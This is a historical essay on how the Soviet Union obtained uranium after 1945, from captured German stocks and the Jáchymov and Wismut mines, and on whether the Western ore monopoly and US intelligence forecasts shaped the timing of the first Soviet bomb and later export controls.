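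Captured oxide was also more useful than the same amount of uranium in the ground, because it had already been mined and milled. The Soviet Union sent it to Plant No. 12, a former munitions factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The plant had 4,500 workers and about 400 buildings. In 1945 it used captured material to make its first kilogram of high-quality uranium metal.

The Soviet search was quick and missed some uranium. At the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, the team took even the switches and wiring but left blocks of pressed uranium oxide among the junk in the backyard. Americans found the blocks when they inspected the institute in July.

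### The secret treaty with Czechoslovakia

Captured uranium could fill the first reactors, but the Soviet Union needed mines to keep them running and build more. Jáchymov, famous for its radium since the start of the century, was an obvious place to begin. According to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, the Red Army occupied the mines in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, and talks about the ore began that month. Ichikawa dates the first Soviet approach to March, which would mean Moscow wanted the uranium before the United States had tested a bomb.

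The Soviet trade attaché in Prague asked for all the ore and the leading role in mining it. The Soviets also proposed an international joint-stock company, but the Czechoslovak government, which was nationalising its industry, refused. President Edvard Beneš objected only to giving up the entire output. His prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, assured him that Moscow would treat deliveries as a "matter of trust and cooperation between allies".

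The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia concluded the treaty on 23 November 1945. It made the Soviet Union the long-term sole buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Each country appointed two members to a permanent commission. The Soviet side could also appoint the technical director and several experts, which gave it much of the control it would have had through a joint company. The text referred only to ores containing "radium and other radioactive elements" and did not mention uranium.

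Zeman suggests that the Soviet drafters may have used the Belgian agreement of September 1944 as a model. The main terms were similar, and Soviet intelligence had kept Stalin and Beria well informed about the Manhattan Project. This is plausible but not proven, because any large country that wanted all of a small country's ore might have asked for a long, secret contract with a single buyer. An important difference between the treaties is that Belgium kept some ore for its own research and left Union Minière to run the mine, whereas Czechoslovakia let the Soviet Union help manage production.

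Czechoslovak ministers did not fully understand what they were selling. One deputy prime minister, who had run the health ministry before the war, seems to have confused uranium with radium and talked about its medical uses. In January 1946 the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped none of his country's uranium would be used for mass destruction. Fierlinger cabled him in alarm, because the speech had drawn attention to a subject the government had secretly promised to keep quiet about.

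The Trust also tried to get the ore, but acted late. Sir Charles Hambro, one of its original British members, visited Prague in March 1946 and asked whether Czechoslovakia would export uranium from Jáchymov. Officials told him the transport system was already overstretched and the country would process the ore locally for radium. He thought this was an excuse. By early 1947 the US government knew about the Soviet treaty.

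### Miners and prisoners at Jáchymov

Jáchymov's ore contained 0.14% uranium in 1946, twice the average in Soviet Central Asia, but output was small at first. Ichikawa says Czechoslovakia supplied 14.5 tonnes of uranium that year, including 3.5 tonnes from other mines.

His later figures are hard to reconcile. He gives a cumulative total of 102 tonnes for 1949, including 84.1 tonnes mined that year. If the total also includes the 14.5 tonnes from 1946, only 3.4 tonnes are left for 1947 and 1948 together, although the mines were expanding quickly. The figures would fit if 102 tonnes was the amount delivered in 1949, some of it mined earlier, but this is a guess.

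Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population and did not have enough miners, so the Soviet Union sent German prisoners of war. Zeman counts 7,966 employees at the Jáchymov enterprise in 1948, including 3,563 prisoners of war. Ichikawa gives 140,000 miners for the whole country in 1949, nearly 18 times as many. The difference in coverage hardly explains the gap, and Ichikawa's figure may have an extra zero.

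The communists took full control of the government in February 1948, and the first 209 convicts arrived at the mines in March 1949. By January 1950 there were 3,980, of whom 41.6% were political prisoners. Officials had agreed to limit this share to a third because the interior ministry worried about having so many political prisoners near the western border.

The CIA's *Uranium Ore Mining in the Jachymov Area* (1950) describes the work at one shaft, Svornost, in February 1949. The agency had not evaluated the information. The shaft was 556 metres deep and had twelve levels. A typical underground shift consisted of 120 prisoners of war and 150 civilians, and only about 55 of the 270 cut rock. In one shift they sent up roughly 100 buckets of ore, weighing 20 to 50 kg each, and about 400 tonnes of waste rock, or 80 to 200 tonnes of waste for every tonne of ore.

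The Svornost mine at Jáchymov raised ore on two shifts a day and used most of the third shift to lower supplies. Working about 340 days a year, it would have produced between 1,400 and 3,400 tonnes of ore annually. At Jáchymov's average grade, this would yield at most 5 tonnes of uranium. The true amount was probably higher, because the miners had already removed much of the waste from the ore.

The mines also had problems that more labour could not solve. The Soviet Union sent 107 experts in early 1947, and Czechoslovak and Soviet managers ended up running two administrative systems side by side. In September a local communist official reported that the mines had met only 60% of the previous month's plan. Zeman thinks the Soviets preferred to mine uranium where the Red Army was in charge, as it was just across the border in Germany.

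### Saxony

The Ore Mountains run along the border between Czechoslovakia and Saxony, which was in the Soviet zone of Germany. In September 1945 Soviet officers set up a department to search for uranium around the old Saxon mining towns of Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt. Production began in April 1946. In 1947 the Soviet Union took over the local mining companies as war reparations and formed a company called Wismut, the German word for bismuth. Wismut's *From the history of Saxon-Thuringian uranium mining* says the name was intended to hide the company's purpose.

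The Soviet Union took the mines as reparations, which gave it more control than the Trust had through its contracts in the Congo. Wismut's Soviet managers could dig as fast as they could find workers.

Nobody knew in August 1945 that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Zeman describes Jáchymov as a kind of decoy, because its reputation drew attention away from the German side of the mountains. Even after mining began, estimates were far too low. Ichikawa cites a Soviet estimate of 1,600 tonnes of uranium in East Germany and 465 tonnes in Czechoslovakia. The Saxon and Thuringian mines eventually delivered 216,350 tonnes to the Soviet Union, about 135 times the estimate for East Germany. Early reserve estimates are often low because they cover only explored rock, and miners find more ore as they dig.

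Output grew quickly. Wismut gives its 1946 production as 17.2 tonnes of uranium. *Wismut region, Germany*, a short history of the mines, gives 145 tonnes for 1947 and over 1,000 tonnes a year by 1950. It calls the 1947 figure a yield from uranium ore, but the 145 tonnes must be the weight of the uranium, not the ore. At the 0.15% grade that Ichikawa reports for 1948, 145 tonnes of ore would have contained only about 200 kg of uranium, far too little to make Saxony the Soviet Union's most important source, as the history says it was.

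If production rose at a steady rate between 1947 and 1950, it would have been about 280 tonnes in 1948 and 530 tonnes in 1949, though the actual increase may have been less even. To produce 1,000 tonnes of uranium from ore containing 0.15%, miners had to dig at least 670,000 tonnes of ore, plus the waste rock around it.

Wismut achieved this mainly by using an enormous number of workers. The mines that it later took over had employed about 300 people in 1945. Estimates of the workforce at its peak vary widely:

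| Source | Workforce |
|---|---|
| Ichikawa | 40,000 at its peak |
| WISE Uranium Project | Up to 130,000 in the early years |
| Wismut | About 200,000 in 1950 and 1951 |
| CIA | 242,000 in 1950, not counting Russians |

Some of these figures may cover only miners, while others include everyone on the payroll. Wismut's own figure is probably the most reliable for total employment, and it is fairly close to that in the CIA's *Number of Wismut A.G. Employees in 1950* (1951), which is also an unevaluated report. The WISE Uranium Project, which collects information on uranium mining, says that many of the early workers were forced labourers. *Wismut region, Germany* puts the number forced to work in the mines at more than 40,000.

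Wismut's *The wild years* acknowledges poor working conditions and a "complete disregard" for the environment in this densely populated region. In the CIA's *Information on Uranium Mining in East Germany*, a dispatcher at a shaft in Annaberg with about 500 people per shift called working conditions and safety very bad. According to Ichikawa, the Soviet doctor Angelina Guskova found narrow tunnels, weak ventilation, frequent fires and temperatures of up to 70°C when she visited Wismut in 1957. Silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing rock dust, was common. Eighty per cent of the cases dated from 1949 to 1951, when Wismut was sacrificing working conditions to raise output as fast as possible.

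### Poor ore from Central Asia and Ukraine

The Soviet Union expanded its own mines at the same time. Most of the effort went into Combine No. 6, a group of mines and processing plants in Central Asia that included Taboshar. The government allotted it 196 million roubles in 1946 and 249 million in 1947. It had 9,897 employees in April 1947 and 21,120 by October 1949. In the early days, workers at these mines had shovelled ore into small wagons and loaded it onto donkeys and camels.

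In 1946 Combine No. 6 mined 18,000 tonnes of ore. The average ore grade in Central Asia was 0.07%, and Soviet plants recovered on average 56% of the uranium in the ore they treated. The yield follows from these three numbers:

18,000 tonnes × 0.0007 = 12.6 tonnes of uranium in the ore

12.6 tonnes × 0.56 = 7.1 tonnes of uranium recovered

This matches the 7 tonnes of metal that Ichikawa reports. The combine dug about 2,600 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal, and almost half the uranium ended up in the waste. At this rate, the combine would have needed 61,000 tonnes of ore for the uranium in one Fat Man bomb, compared with as little as 43 tonnes of the best Congolese ore.

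Combine No. 6 could increase its output by mining more ore, finding richer ore or recovering more of the uranium. Even if its plants had lost no uranium in 1946, they would have produced only 12.6 tonnes. At its actual 1946 rate, the combine would have taken 21 years to produce enough uranium to fill reactor A, so the Soviet Union had to mine much more rock or get uranium elsewhere.

The Soviet Union sent out 90 prospecting parties in 1945 alone. By January 1947, their finds had raised the estimate of Soviet reserves to about 1,400 tonnes, probably measured as uranium metal. In Ukraine, prospectors found uranium in iron mines, where shafts and railways might already exist. They did not find the very large Soviet deposits until the 1950s.

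According to Ichikawa, the mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus produced 13,500 tonnes of ore in 1946, and plants extracted 13.4 tonnes of uranium from it. But he gives an average grade of 0.05% for the two main Ukrainian mines. At that grade, all the ore together would have contained only 6.8 tonnes of uranium, about half the reported output. The ore from the North Caucasus may have been much richer, or the figures may come from records that counted different things.

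### Adding up the supply

The published yearly figures are incomplete. The table below gives tonnes of uranium and leaves gaps where there is no usable number.

| Year | Soviet mines | Foreign sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | About 6 in stock in May | Up to about 254 in captured German stocks |
| 1946 | 38.8 by subtraction, or 20.4 by adding the mining regions | 62, apparently including 17.2 from Saxony and 14.5 from Czechoslovakia |
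| 1947 | – | 145 from Saxony |
| 1948 | – | About 280 from Saxony (interpolated) |
| 1949 | – | About 530 from Saxony (interpolated) and 84.1 from Czechoslovakia |
| 1950 | – | Over 1,000 from Saxony |

Only 1946 has a total for both domestic and foreign uranium. Ichikawa puts that total at 100.8 tonnes, counted as metal, of which 62 tonnes came from abroad. This leaves 38.8 tonnes for the Soviet mines, but the regional figures of 7 tonnes from Central Asia and 13.4 tonnes from Ukraine and the North Caucasus add up to only 20.4 tonnes.

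The lower figure fits better with another statement in Ichikawa's review, that domestic uranium covered less than half of F-1's needs, or under 23 tonnes, by the end of 1946. The higher figure may include uranium in concentrate that had not yet been made into metal. Either way, most of the year's supply was foreign.

Saxony and Czechoslovakia together account for 31.7 of the 62 tonnes of foreign uranium. Some of the rest probably came from Bulgaria, where the Soviet Union took over the Bukhovo mine in 1945. Some may also have come from captured material that Soviet officials counted only when they used it.

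Ichikawa's production totals for later years seem to mix ore with metal. He says that the amount of uranium ore mined rose from 471 tonnes in 1945 to 2,080.7 tonnes in 1950. The 1945 figure could well be ore, because it is close to the 430 tonnes that the NKVD counted that spring. The 1950 figure cannot be, because Combine No. 6 alone had mined 18,000 tonnes of ore in 1946. Ichikawa also says that the 1950 amount was enough for two years, but 2,080.7 tonnes of ore at 0.06% would contain little more than a tonne of uranium. The 1950 figure is almost certainly the uranium content of the whole supply, including Wismut's output, so comparing it with the 1945 figure does not show how fast production grew.

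Wismut says that the bomb tested in August 1949 used uranium from the Ore Mountains. Oleynikov emphasises the captured stocks and says that the fuel in the early Soviet reactors was mostly German. Both could be right. The plutonium for the bomb came from reactor A, which received its first load of 150 tonnes in 1948. The captured oxide could have supplied most of that load, and Saxony had produced another 162 tonnes by the end of 1947. Soviet mines could also have contributed, but without their output figures for 1947 and 1948 it is impossible to tell how much.

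## How much the ore monopoly delayed the Soviet bomb

The uranium shortage created by the Combined Development Trust probably delayed the first Soviet test by less than a year. The Trust also convinced Americans that uranium was scarce. That belief lasted until the test and helped persuade intelligence analysts that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953.

### Filling two reactors

The research reactor F-1 and the production reactor A together needed 196 tonnes of uranium, and in May 1945 Kurchatov had about 6. The table below shows how long he would have had to wait for the rest, with all amounts in tonnes of uranium.

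| Sources available | Stock in summer 1945 | Later supply | Date with 196 tonnes in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 tonnes captured in Germany | 260 | Not needed | Summer 1945 |
| Only 170 tonnes captured | 176 | 52 in 1946 | About May 1946 |
| Nothing captured, but mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia | 6 | 52 in 1946, about 180 in 1947 | About October 1947 |
| Soviet mines only, at their 1946 rate | 6 | 20 to 39 a year | Late 1950 to spring 1955 |

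The 52 tonnes for 1946 is the known output of the Soviet, Saxon and Czechoslovak mines. Only Saxony has a usable figure for 1947, so the 180 tonnes for that year includes the other mines at their 1946 output. The dates are based on steady production within each year, but output was rising, so the true dates would be a little later.

By this estimate, the captured German stock gave Kurchatov his uranium about two years early. Oleynikov reports, citing Khariton, that Kurchatov himself thought it had saved the project only one year.

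The two figures are compatible because reactor A was not ready for its uranium until 1948. The German stock saved time mainly by letting F-1 start sooner. The mines alone would not have supplied F-1's 46 tonnes until around October 1946. If it then took six to twelve months to turn the ore into fuel, F-1 would have started between April and October 1947, four to ten months after its actual start on Christmas Day 1946. Kurchatov's figure of one year is a little above that range, but the range depends on a guess about processing time.

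The delay the Trust caused is separate from the time the Soviet Union saved by capturing German uranium oxide. Once Kurchatov had that oxide, he had enough uranium for both reactors, or would have it within a year. If the Soviet Union had been free to buy Congolese ore in 1946, the ore would have added to a stock of oxide that no reactor was ready to use.

The last row of the table is closest to what Groves hoped for, a Soviet Union limited to the ore inside its own borders. It overstates the wait, because the Soviet mines were expanding. But it suggests that the monopoly could have delayed the Soviet bomb by several years if the Soviet army had not occupied eastern Germany.

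### Other causes of the timetable

Stalin made the bomb an urgent project only after Hiroshima. He put a special committee in charge of it by decree on 20 August 1945, and the first Soviet test followed four years and nine days later. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says the American project took three and a half years. A Soviet project with unlimited uranium and the American pace would therefore have finished about six months sooner.

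The Soviet project might have worked faster than the Americans, because it had their results. *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb, describes how much material the Soviets stole. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, Kurchatov mentioned a new batch of about 3,000 pages in September 1944, and a physicist who joined the secret police after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. The stolen pages included descriptions of reactors.

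In 1946, American officials were deciding what to tell the United Nations about atomic energy. The official *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) gives their rough estimate that disclosing such information might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb in five years. The stolen papers may have saved more time because they were more detailed. If they saved one year, a Soviet project without shortages might have taken two and a half years, so all the shortages together would have delayed it by about eighteen months.

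Uranium ore was only one of those shortages. Riehl's team at Elektrostal needed extremely pure calcium, which they heated with a uranium compound to make uranium metal. Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or of cadmium, because both absorb neutrons.

The Soviet Union had almost no calcium industry, so it turned to a chemical works at Bitterfeld in its zone of Germany. Lowenhaupt, one of the American intelligence analysts who followed this trade, recalls the work in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In April 1946 the Soviet authorities ordered the works to expand production to 30 tons a month, but large-scale output began only towards the end of the year. For much of 1946, then, the project was probably shorter of pure calcium than of uranium oxide. At full output, the works produced enough calcium each month to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal, so it could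 supply the calcium for reactor A's whole load in about three months.

More ore would not have shortened several other steps towards the bomb. Both reactors needed very pure graphite, which slows neutrons down so that uranium-235 captures them more easily. Reactor A had a power of 100,000 kilowatts, and at the rates in the official American account of 1945 it would have made 6 kg of plutonium in one to three months. At least eight months passed between loading the reactor and testing the bomb, while engineers brought the reactor up to power, extracted the plutonium and built the weapon.

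From first reactor to first bomb test, the Soviet project took almost exactly as long as the American one. The Americans started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, thirty-one and a half months later. The Soviet interval was thirty-two months. This similarity makes a long delay after 1946 unlikely, but it does not rule out a shorter one, because espionage may have made up for time lost to ore shortages.

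A shortage of ore could have delayed the project before the war ended, when Laboratory No. 2 had too little uranium for even a research reactor. But the laboratory was small, and Soviet chemists did not make their first kilogram of uranium metal until the autumn of 1944. Even with more ore, the project would have had to wait for the chemists to turn it into metal.

Gordin thinks uranium mattered more than this. He says the monopoly "significantly hampered" the Soviet project, and he lists the uranium shortage among its main obstacles, along with ruined industry and the needs of civilians. His argument is more convincing for the arsenal than for the first bomb. By the analysts' figures, a ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so reactor A's first load could supply 30 to 60 kg, enough for five to ten bombs. To make more, the Soviet Union had to refill the reactor and fill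 others, which took new uranium from the mines. Each ton also took a lot of labour to produce because the ore was poor. Gordin says the project overcame this because Stalin could impose the burden on an impoverished population without facing unrest.

### Groves's twenty years

In the autumn of 1945 Groves made three forecasts of how long another country would need to build a bomb. In September he told the War Department that with a major effort the Soviet Union would need three years to master the science and five to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy it would probably take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". Four days later he sent Patterson his letter on the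 Trust's 97% share of current uranium output.

Groves had reasons for his forecast other than the ore, although the timing suggests a link. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces the forecast to what American industrialists told Groves about Soviet industry. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, the company that built the Hanford reactors, described building an ammonia plant in Moscow where the workers let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford.

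DuPont's president was less dismissive. On 1 June he told a government committee that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. His estimate was close to the actual time. Union Carbide's vice-president gave the longest estimate, at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium without American know-how. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not require such a plant.

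Groves still held this view in 1948, when he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He explained that most of the blueprints for Oak Ridge would cover about 500 acres. His argument was based on the difficulty of the engineering and did not depend on the supply of ore.

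People with less access to secrets often gave shorter estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might need six years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, taking into account uranium access, talent and industry. Gordin sees a general pattern in which the best-informed people gave the longest forecasts. Those people knew about both the ore monopoly and the size of the American plants, so the pattern doesn't establish which of the two misled them.

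### Doubting the reactors instead of the ore

American intelligence analysts made less extreme forecasts than Groves, but they also expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for the government's forecast. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's estimates from 1946 onward.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Likely date |
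|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| 15 December 1947 | "Almost certain" not before 1951 | "Doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The estimate of June 1947 shows most clearly how the ore figures misled people. An engineer from Bitterfeld had told the Americans about the calcium order in December 1946, and they had confirmed it by mid-January. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year outside its atomic programme. Analysts inferred from the quantity ordered that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500,000 kilowatts.

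American analysts then compared the reactors with their estimates of Soviet ore, which were 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They concluded that these reserves could not support a project of that size. Lowenhaupt says nobody considered that Soviet planners might have, or expect to find, more uranium than Americans knew about, and he calls this failure "hubris".

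Even by the analysts' own figures, the Soviet Union had enough uranium for a bomb. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, more than twice what F-1 and A needed together. With the reserves, the total was about 2,640 tons. By Lowenhaupt's account, two reactors like those at Hanford would need 200 tons to start and about 500 tons a year after that, so the supply would have lasted almost five years. A shortage that far off might limit the number of bombs in the 1950s, but it was a poor reason to doubt that the Soviet Union could build the first one.

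The reserve figure was a reasonable guess. Early Soviet estimates for the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia add up to about 3,500 tonnes, only a third more than the American total. But the American analysts treated the known ore as a limit, while the Soviet government built reactors and kept prospecting. Saxony and Thuringia alone eventually produced almost a hundred times the 2,200 tons.

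The analysts' earliest date, January 1950, was wrong for a different reason. They thought the Soviet Union had only just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, with a small pilot reactor at most, and they added the time the Americans had then taken to make a bomb. If they had known that the Soviet reactor F-1 started on Christmas Day 1946, the same method would have given them early August 1949, a few weeks before the actual test on 29 August. Assumptions about ore did not cause this five-month error. They had more influence on the analysts' decision to treat January 1950 as the worst case instead of the likely one.

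The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, said that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The scanned original is dated 6 July, the date Steury also gives. A transcript has 25 July, probably because the transcriber mistook the postal district in the agency's address, "Washington 25, D.C.", for the day.

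Because of the higher estimate of ore reserves, the CIA forecast more Soviet bombs, but it kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first one. It expected at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. So by 1948 the 1953 date did not depend directly on the total amount of ore. Steury thinks the date probably reflected a belief that commercial isolation, including American controls on equipment such as vacuum pumps, was slowing the project.

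The calcium and ore figures still did not match in mid-1949. Lowenhaupt says the Soviets' 680 tons of distilled calcium could have produced at least 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate was lower, with 850 tons probable and 1,320 the maximum. The analysts accepted the ore estimate and assumed one Hanford-sized reactor instead of two, or else a heavy-water reactor.

Heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor, had become another source of error. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there was definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even a rumour of suitable graphite. He thought that if the Soviet Union relied on heavy water alone, it could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the plutonium for the first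 test came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk. The calcium's purity had been a clue, since graphite reactors tolerate fewer impurities than heavy-water ones.

Arneson also expected the Soviet Union to exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year. He saw that a country short of uranium might leave it in the reactor longer, which would double the plutonium from each ton at some extra risk. But he was again estimating how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1957.

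On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later (Burr 2009, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, then complained that estimates of Soviet ore had rested entirely on geological reasoning. The surveys behind those estimates dated from before the war.

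Several other explanations are possible. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geological surveys more than reports from spies. He also notes that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, two reviewers blame the exclusion of outside scientists from government after the war. None of these rules out the ore explanation, because an office with little time and few outside critics would have found it easy to keep using an old reserve figure.

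### Policy and faith in ore

In *The Winning Weapon*, the historian Gregg Herken (1988) argues that trust in the atomic monopoly shaped American policy. He describes diplomats who tried to use the bomb as an absolute advantage in negotiations with the Soviet Union and failed in the Berlin crisis of 1948. The State Department opposed scientists who wanted international cooperation on atomic energy.

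The ore monopoly matters to this argument because it made the advantage look durable. A government has less reason to seek an agreement quickly if it expects its rival to take twenty years to build a bomb rather than four. Rocky Flats Facts' summary of *The Winning Weapon* connects Groves's forecast of 15 to 20 years to his belief that he had gained control of the world's supply.

Few people knew about the monopoly because the Trust's success was highly classified, so Herken's argument cannot explain the confidence of officials or journalists who had never heard of it. According to Houghton, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and after the test he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. That sounds more like contempt than a calculation about uranium. Groves also had industrial reasons for predicting that the Soviets would take a long time. Herken's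 argument is strongest for the small group who received Groves's reports, and even for them the ore monopoly probably reinforced a confidence they already had.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 relied on ore for the opposite purpose, to give up the American monopoly in stages. Its board of consultants, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, admitted that the monopoly could not last and said the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

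The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It called control of the ore "the first job". National mining would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove that a country meant to build a bomb. If anyone other than the Authority opened a mine, that would be a "red light", or warning sign. The board hoped this would limit the need for large-scale inspection to raw materials.

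The plan depended on the rarity of rich ore, which meant that the areas to control were "relatively limited". Poor ore is much more widespread. The Soviet Union was soon getting some of its poor ore from Ukrainian iron mines, where a new shaft would not have looked suspicious. The board partly anticipated this problem, and wanted the Authority to study ways of recovering uranium from materials that contained only small quantities and to have a permanent right to resurvey any region. Governments never adopted the plan, so nobody found out whether Stalin would have let foreign geologists into Central Asia.

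The board relied on more than control of ore, though. The Authority would also have owned every plutonium reactor and enrichment plant, and the board thought the whole effort from mine to bomb would be too large to hide. American intelligence work partly supports that judgment. By 1947, without any right to enter the Soviet Union, analysts had identified the uranium plant at Elektrostal from intercepted letters, a scientist's account of his job interview there and railway shipments of ore and calcium. They misjudged the size and speed of the project, but they knew it existed. Under the board's rules, its existence would have been enough to raise the alarm.

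## From withholding ore to withholding equipment, 1946 to 1994

The first equipment embargo against the Soviet bomb began in April 1946, when American officials put vacuum pumps under export control. This stopped an order that Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York, had recently placed. The United States and Britain were still buying up ore. But within about ten years uranium was too plentiful for anyone to corner, and Western governments came to rely on controlling equipment exports instead.

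### Pumps and steel for Bitterfeld

The calcium works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, also needed vacuum pumps, which it had ordered from Pfeiffer, a firm in Wetzlar in the American zone. The works purified calcium for making Soviet uranium metal by distilling it at high temperatures in containers made of a heat-resistant steel called Sicromal. In mid-1947 the Americans learned that the works was short of Sicromal and that Pfeiffer was behind schedule on the pumps. The US Army's European headquarters promptly stopped all shipments of pumps and Sicromal to the Soviet zone.

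Lowenhaupt is uncertain how much these controls slowed the Soviet project, "if at all", but he is sure they forced Soviet-bloc industry to make a wider range of goods. He calls the American list of April 1946 a "COCOM" list, but it must have been solely American, because CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the communist countries, did not start work until January 1950.

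He has good reason to doubt the effect. By mid-1949, two years after the army stopped the pump shipments, American analysts still credited the Soviet Union with 680 tons of distilled calcium. Lowenhaupt also thinks Bitterfeld stopped distilling for about a year from July 1948 because a new Soviet plant had taken over. If he is right, a country with almost no calcium industry in 1945 had built its own distillation plant in about three years. The embargo was not the only reason for the plant, because Soviet officials had ordered the engineering plans by March 1947, before the army acted.

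British intelligence also considered sabotage. In spring 1948 Eric Welsh, who led Britain's atomic intelligence office, suggested that his agent at Bitterfeld add neutron-absorbing boron to the calcium to spoil the uranium. Welsh worried that routine tests would expose the agent, so the Americans provided boron that would do the same damage in smaller amounts. It was nearly 90% boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, compared with 20% in natural boron. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling the calcium, the agent refused to add the larger dose that undistilled calcium required, and the Soviet test of August 1949 made the plan pointless.

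### The uranium boom

The ore monopoly had worked partly because few people had ever looked for uranium. From 1947 the US government paid prospectors to look for it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, was the only legal buyer of American ore. According to Ringholz in *Utah's Uranium Boom*, it guaranteed minimum prices for ten years and offered a $10,000 bonus for each new deposit of high-grade ore that a prospector found and brought into production.

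Charles Steen, an oil geologist who had lost his job and was working as a carpenter, was one of the people who responded. He did not own a radiation detector, but in July 1952 he struck the country's largest deposit of high-grade ore near Moab, Utah, in an area that Manhattan Project engineers had labelled worthless. By the mid-1950s almost 600 producers were shipping ore from the Colorado Plateau.

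Utah alone produced 6.5 million pounds of uranium in 1960, or about 2,970 tonnes. If that figure is for oxide, it is more than twice what the Manhattan Project obtained from the whole plateau by the end of 1946. The average value was $4.26 a pound in both 1955 and 1960, consistent with a guaranteed price. Eventually the commission had more uranium than it wanted and announced that expanding production was "no longer in the interest of the Government".

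After the war, Canada let private prospectors back in and guaranteed prices too. The prospectors found large deposits in Ontario and Saskatchewan. In South Africa, the uranium was in ore that gold mines were already digging up, so another industry had paid for the mining, as with the vanadium waste in Colorado. The first South African plant to extract uranium opened in 1952.

The Soviet Union relied more on new detectors. Until 1950 its prospectors found uranium mainly by testing iron ore for radioactivity. In the 1950s they began carrying gamma-ray detectors on freight trains, aeroplanes and helicopters, which let them search large areas quickly. Ichikawa says they found one large deposit after another in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and that uranium was no longer scarce by the mid-1960s. The estimate of Soviet reserves rose to 265,000 tonnes, almost 190 times the figure for January 1947.

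Soviet ore remained poor: the standard was 0.2% oxide, but plants accepted ore with as little as 0.02%. Groves's committee had thought a revolution in extraction technique necessary, and underground leaching was part of it. Engineers pump a chemical solution into the rock to dissolve the uranium, then bring the liquid to the surface. A Soviet trial in 1956 failed because engineers had no compact material to capture the uranium from the liquid. Ion-exchange resins solved this, and the Soviet Union used them on a large scale from 1965. In 1970 it produced 17,500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill its first two reactors almost ninety times.

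The Trust became the Combined Development Agency in 1948. It kept buying uranium, including South Africa's, but mainly to supply the American and British weapons programmes. It could no longer keep the metal from a determined rival. Shinkolobwe, the mine the monopoly had depended on, closed in 1960.

### Reactors and centrifuges

Once uranium was plentiful, governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on the steps between ore and bomb. In the 1970s few countries could build the reactors and plants that these steps required. India's nuclear test of May 1974 showed how much imports could help, because its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

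Later that year a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment. Selling anything on the list triggered a requirement that the buyer accept international inspection to check that it was not using the goods for explosives. The main exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the Indian test. In its own guidelines, published in 1978, the group also asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment technology and plants that separate plutonium.

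Pakistan exposed the main weakness of these lists. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, went home at the end of 1975 with designs for enrichment centrifuges. The supplier lists covered enrichment plants and equipment made specially for them, but Pakistan bought many of the parts separately from European firms. These included vacuum valves, strong steel and inverters (which control motor speed), all of which had ordinary industrial uses. Britain placed export controls on inverters in 1978, after a British company had already sold some to Pakistan.

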